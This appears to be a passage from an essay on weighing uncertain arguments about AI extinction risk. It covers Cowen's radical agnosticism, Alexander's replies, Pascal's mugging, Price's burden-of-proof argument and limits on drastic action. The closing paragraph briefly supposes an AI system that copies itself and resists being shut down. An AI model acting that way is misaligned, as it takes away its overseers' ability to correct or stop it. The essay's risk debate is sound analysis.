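*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the Large Hadron Collider's safety, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point about a model that gives an incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. Nearly all the doubt about the result should come from the chance that the model is wrong. Yudkowsky's 99.5% chance of doom is less extreme, but a reader who was 90% confident in his argument, and put the chance of doom at 5% if the argument is wrong, would still come down to about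 90%.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument, and conclude that even if it had a 90% chance of failing, the report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

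### If nobody can predict what AI will do

Tyler Cowen recommends a policy for AI that is close to Alexander's, but he bases it on how unpredictable the future is. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He thinks people should respond to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, rather than try to refute them on the doomers' own terms.

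Cowen also distrusts long arguments about the future in particular. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than a world in which many things continue to fit together, so the longer you argue, the more pessimistic you become. In effect, he claims that arguments for disaster have a low likelihood ratio. That is a plausible reason to discount them, but not to assume their conclusion is false.

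Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Looking for a better version of the argument, he suggested Cowen might mean that hardly anything has ever killed off a species like ours, so the base rate is low. Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. Base rates also raise the reference-class problem again. We could count major inventions, none of which has wiped us out, or more intelligent species that replaced their ancestors, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*.

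Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possibilities. Alexander replies that you can list dozens of things the aliens might want, from trading for uranium to converting us to their religion, without making it any less likely that they will kill us. Otherwise, you could make the danger as small as you liked by thinking of additional harmless stories.

Alexander's own rule for complete uncertainty has a similar problem. He thinks that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But if you know only that a bloxor is red, blue or green, you can't give each colour 50%, because the total would be 150%. The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, which is what he had complained about. But he doesn't apply the rule to AI. He put the risk of extinction at 33% after thinking about the evidence.

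Cowen replied the same day in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's post was "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is coming whatever anyone thinks about it, and had left out China and the idea that we can't make AI much safer until we have seen more of it. He also invoked Knightian uncertainty, economists' term for situations in which nobody can assign meaningful probabilities.

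Cowen is right that his essay contains a different argument. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so we can't choose to stay as we are. If so, a person deciding whether to board a risky plane is a bad comparison, because that person can choose not to board. Cowen also doesn't want people to ignore the danger altogether, since he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

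But this argument also relies on predictions. Cowen expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harm considerably, sees no prospect of international cooperation, and thinks a pause would help China. If nobody can foresee the consequences of AI, he can't foresee these either. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* made the general point that radical uncertainty should moderate both optimism and pessimism. In the table above, both columns likewise move towards the fallback figure as confidence falls.

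### Small probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Even a low estimate of a risk can be a good reason to act. Price (2023) suggests his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before you can ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, which carried seven people. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. Price thinks we should demand at least that level of safety from a technology that might kill eight billion people.

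A cheap precaution against AI doom can save many lives on average even if doom is unlikely. If the risk is 2% and the precaution removes a hundredth of it, bringing it down to 1.98%, that saves an average of 1.6 million of the eight billion people alive. At Ruth's original 0.1%, the same proportional reduction would still save 80,000.

However, high stakes don't justify a precaution that is as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it, because its expected benefit is zero. Somebody has to argue that the precaution will help, and a person who takes this stance has no more reason to trust that argument than the original argument for doom. So high stakes favour precautions whose benefits are easy to see, such as having outsiders test a system before its release.

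Price also infers that the two sides carry different burdens of proof. Someone who wants us to take a risk seriously needs only to show that it isn't negligible, whereas someone who wants us to dismiss it needs to be extremely sure. Price accuses *Nature*'s editors of forgetting this when they urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He claims only that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to rule doom out, not that it is likely.

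Pascal's mugging is the standard objection to letting the size of a claimed payoff make up for its improbability. However much Pascal doubts the mugger, the mugger can easily promise a larger reward, so anyone who reasons this way can be talked into handing over his wallet. The stance protects you from this because you refuse to pay no matter how good the argument sounds.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his principle, and thinks the practical answer is to consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the worry isn't relevant to AI, where the estimates are "very far from tiny". He is right about the estimates. Pascal gave the mugger a chance of one in 10 quadrillion. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended up at 0.12% for existential catastrophe from AI, which is about twelve trillion times Pascal's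 figure, and the typical AI researcher's estimate is higher still.

Someone who takes this stance may object that many of those estimates come from people who trusted arguments he doesn't. That could justify a lower figure, but nothing close to one in 10 quadrillion. To be that confident that AI won't destroy us, he would need a reassuring argument with almost no chance of containing a mistake, and he shouldn't believe he has one, because he doubts his own ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

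Pascal's mugging is more relevant to individual decisions. Suppose you accept that the risk is 2%, and a charity tells you that your donation has a one in 10 billion chance of preventing the disaster. On average this would save 0.8 lives, which sounds like a bargain. But nobody can measure a chance of one in 10 billion, and the charity could just as easily have said one in a billion or one in a trillion. You are in Pascal's position, even though the danger is not far-fetched. It is safer to ask whether the charity's work would noticeably help if many people supported it.

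### Limits that both sides could accept

The most useful way to limit the stance is to restrict the questions it applies to. Alexander, Yudkowsky and the LessWrong commenter all accept that some people should sometimes distrust their own judgement, and they differ mainly over how often. A reader can apply the stance to forecasts of what a superintelligence would want, since he can't check them and has no record of judging such things well. He shouldn't apply it to whether a particular break-in happened, or to a sum he can do himself. Someone whose job is to look for dangers shouldn't adopt it as a working method either, because the job requires checking for dangers rather than assuming there are none.

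He should also say what would move him, and then check that something occasionally does. Mowshowitz's advice to the queen applies to individuals too. If he has used the stance for ten years and no warning has ever changed his mind, either he has heard no true ones or he is rejecting warnings whether or not they are true. To find out which, he could keep a list of the frightening arguments he declined to believe and look at it every few years. If several have turned out to be right, the policy is making him ignore more real risks than he thought.

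Critics and defenders could also agree to demand more before a drastic action than before an investigation. A doctor who thinks a lump on an arm has a 2% chance of being cancerous will order a biopsy, but she won't amputate. Suppose a disaster would destroy 1,000 units of value. A research programme that uses 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A worldwide halt that sacrifices 100 units and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only above 20%. If you think extinction would be ten times as bad, both thresholds fall by a factor of ten, but the halt still needs a probability twenty times as high as the research does.

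This calculation leaves out the chance that a drastic action will itself cause a disaster. Yudkowsky was prepared to enforce a halt with airstrikes on data centres. Cowen responded that if an argument consistently leads to such proposals, its method and premises may need radical re-examination. An alarming conclusion doesn't show that the premises are false, but bombing another country's data centres could start a war. Anyone who expects the bombing to prevent extinction is relying on a second uncertain forecast, about how that country would respond. Fixed principles of the kind Buterin recommends would rule out the bombing even for someone who couldn't refute the case for it. Governments have also done harm by acting on environmental alarms, at least by Green and Armstrong's disputed count.

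Defenders of the stance have to apply this limit to the other side too. Building a superintelligence could be at least as irreversible as bombing a data centre, and Cowen, in advising people to "take the plunge", asks them to accept that risk because of an argument about history, China and American decline. Someone who won't support a drastic halt because he distrusts the case for it has the same reason not to support a drastic acceleration. He can still disagree with his critics about whether the next step in AI development is drastic. A company that releases a slightly better model can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it may be impossible to withdraw a system that can copy itself and resist being shut down.
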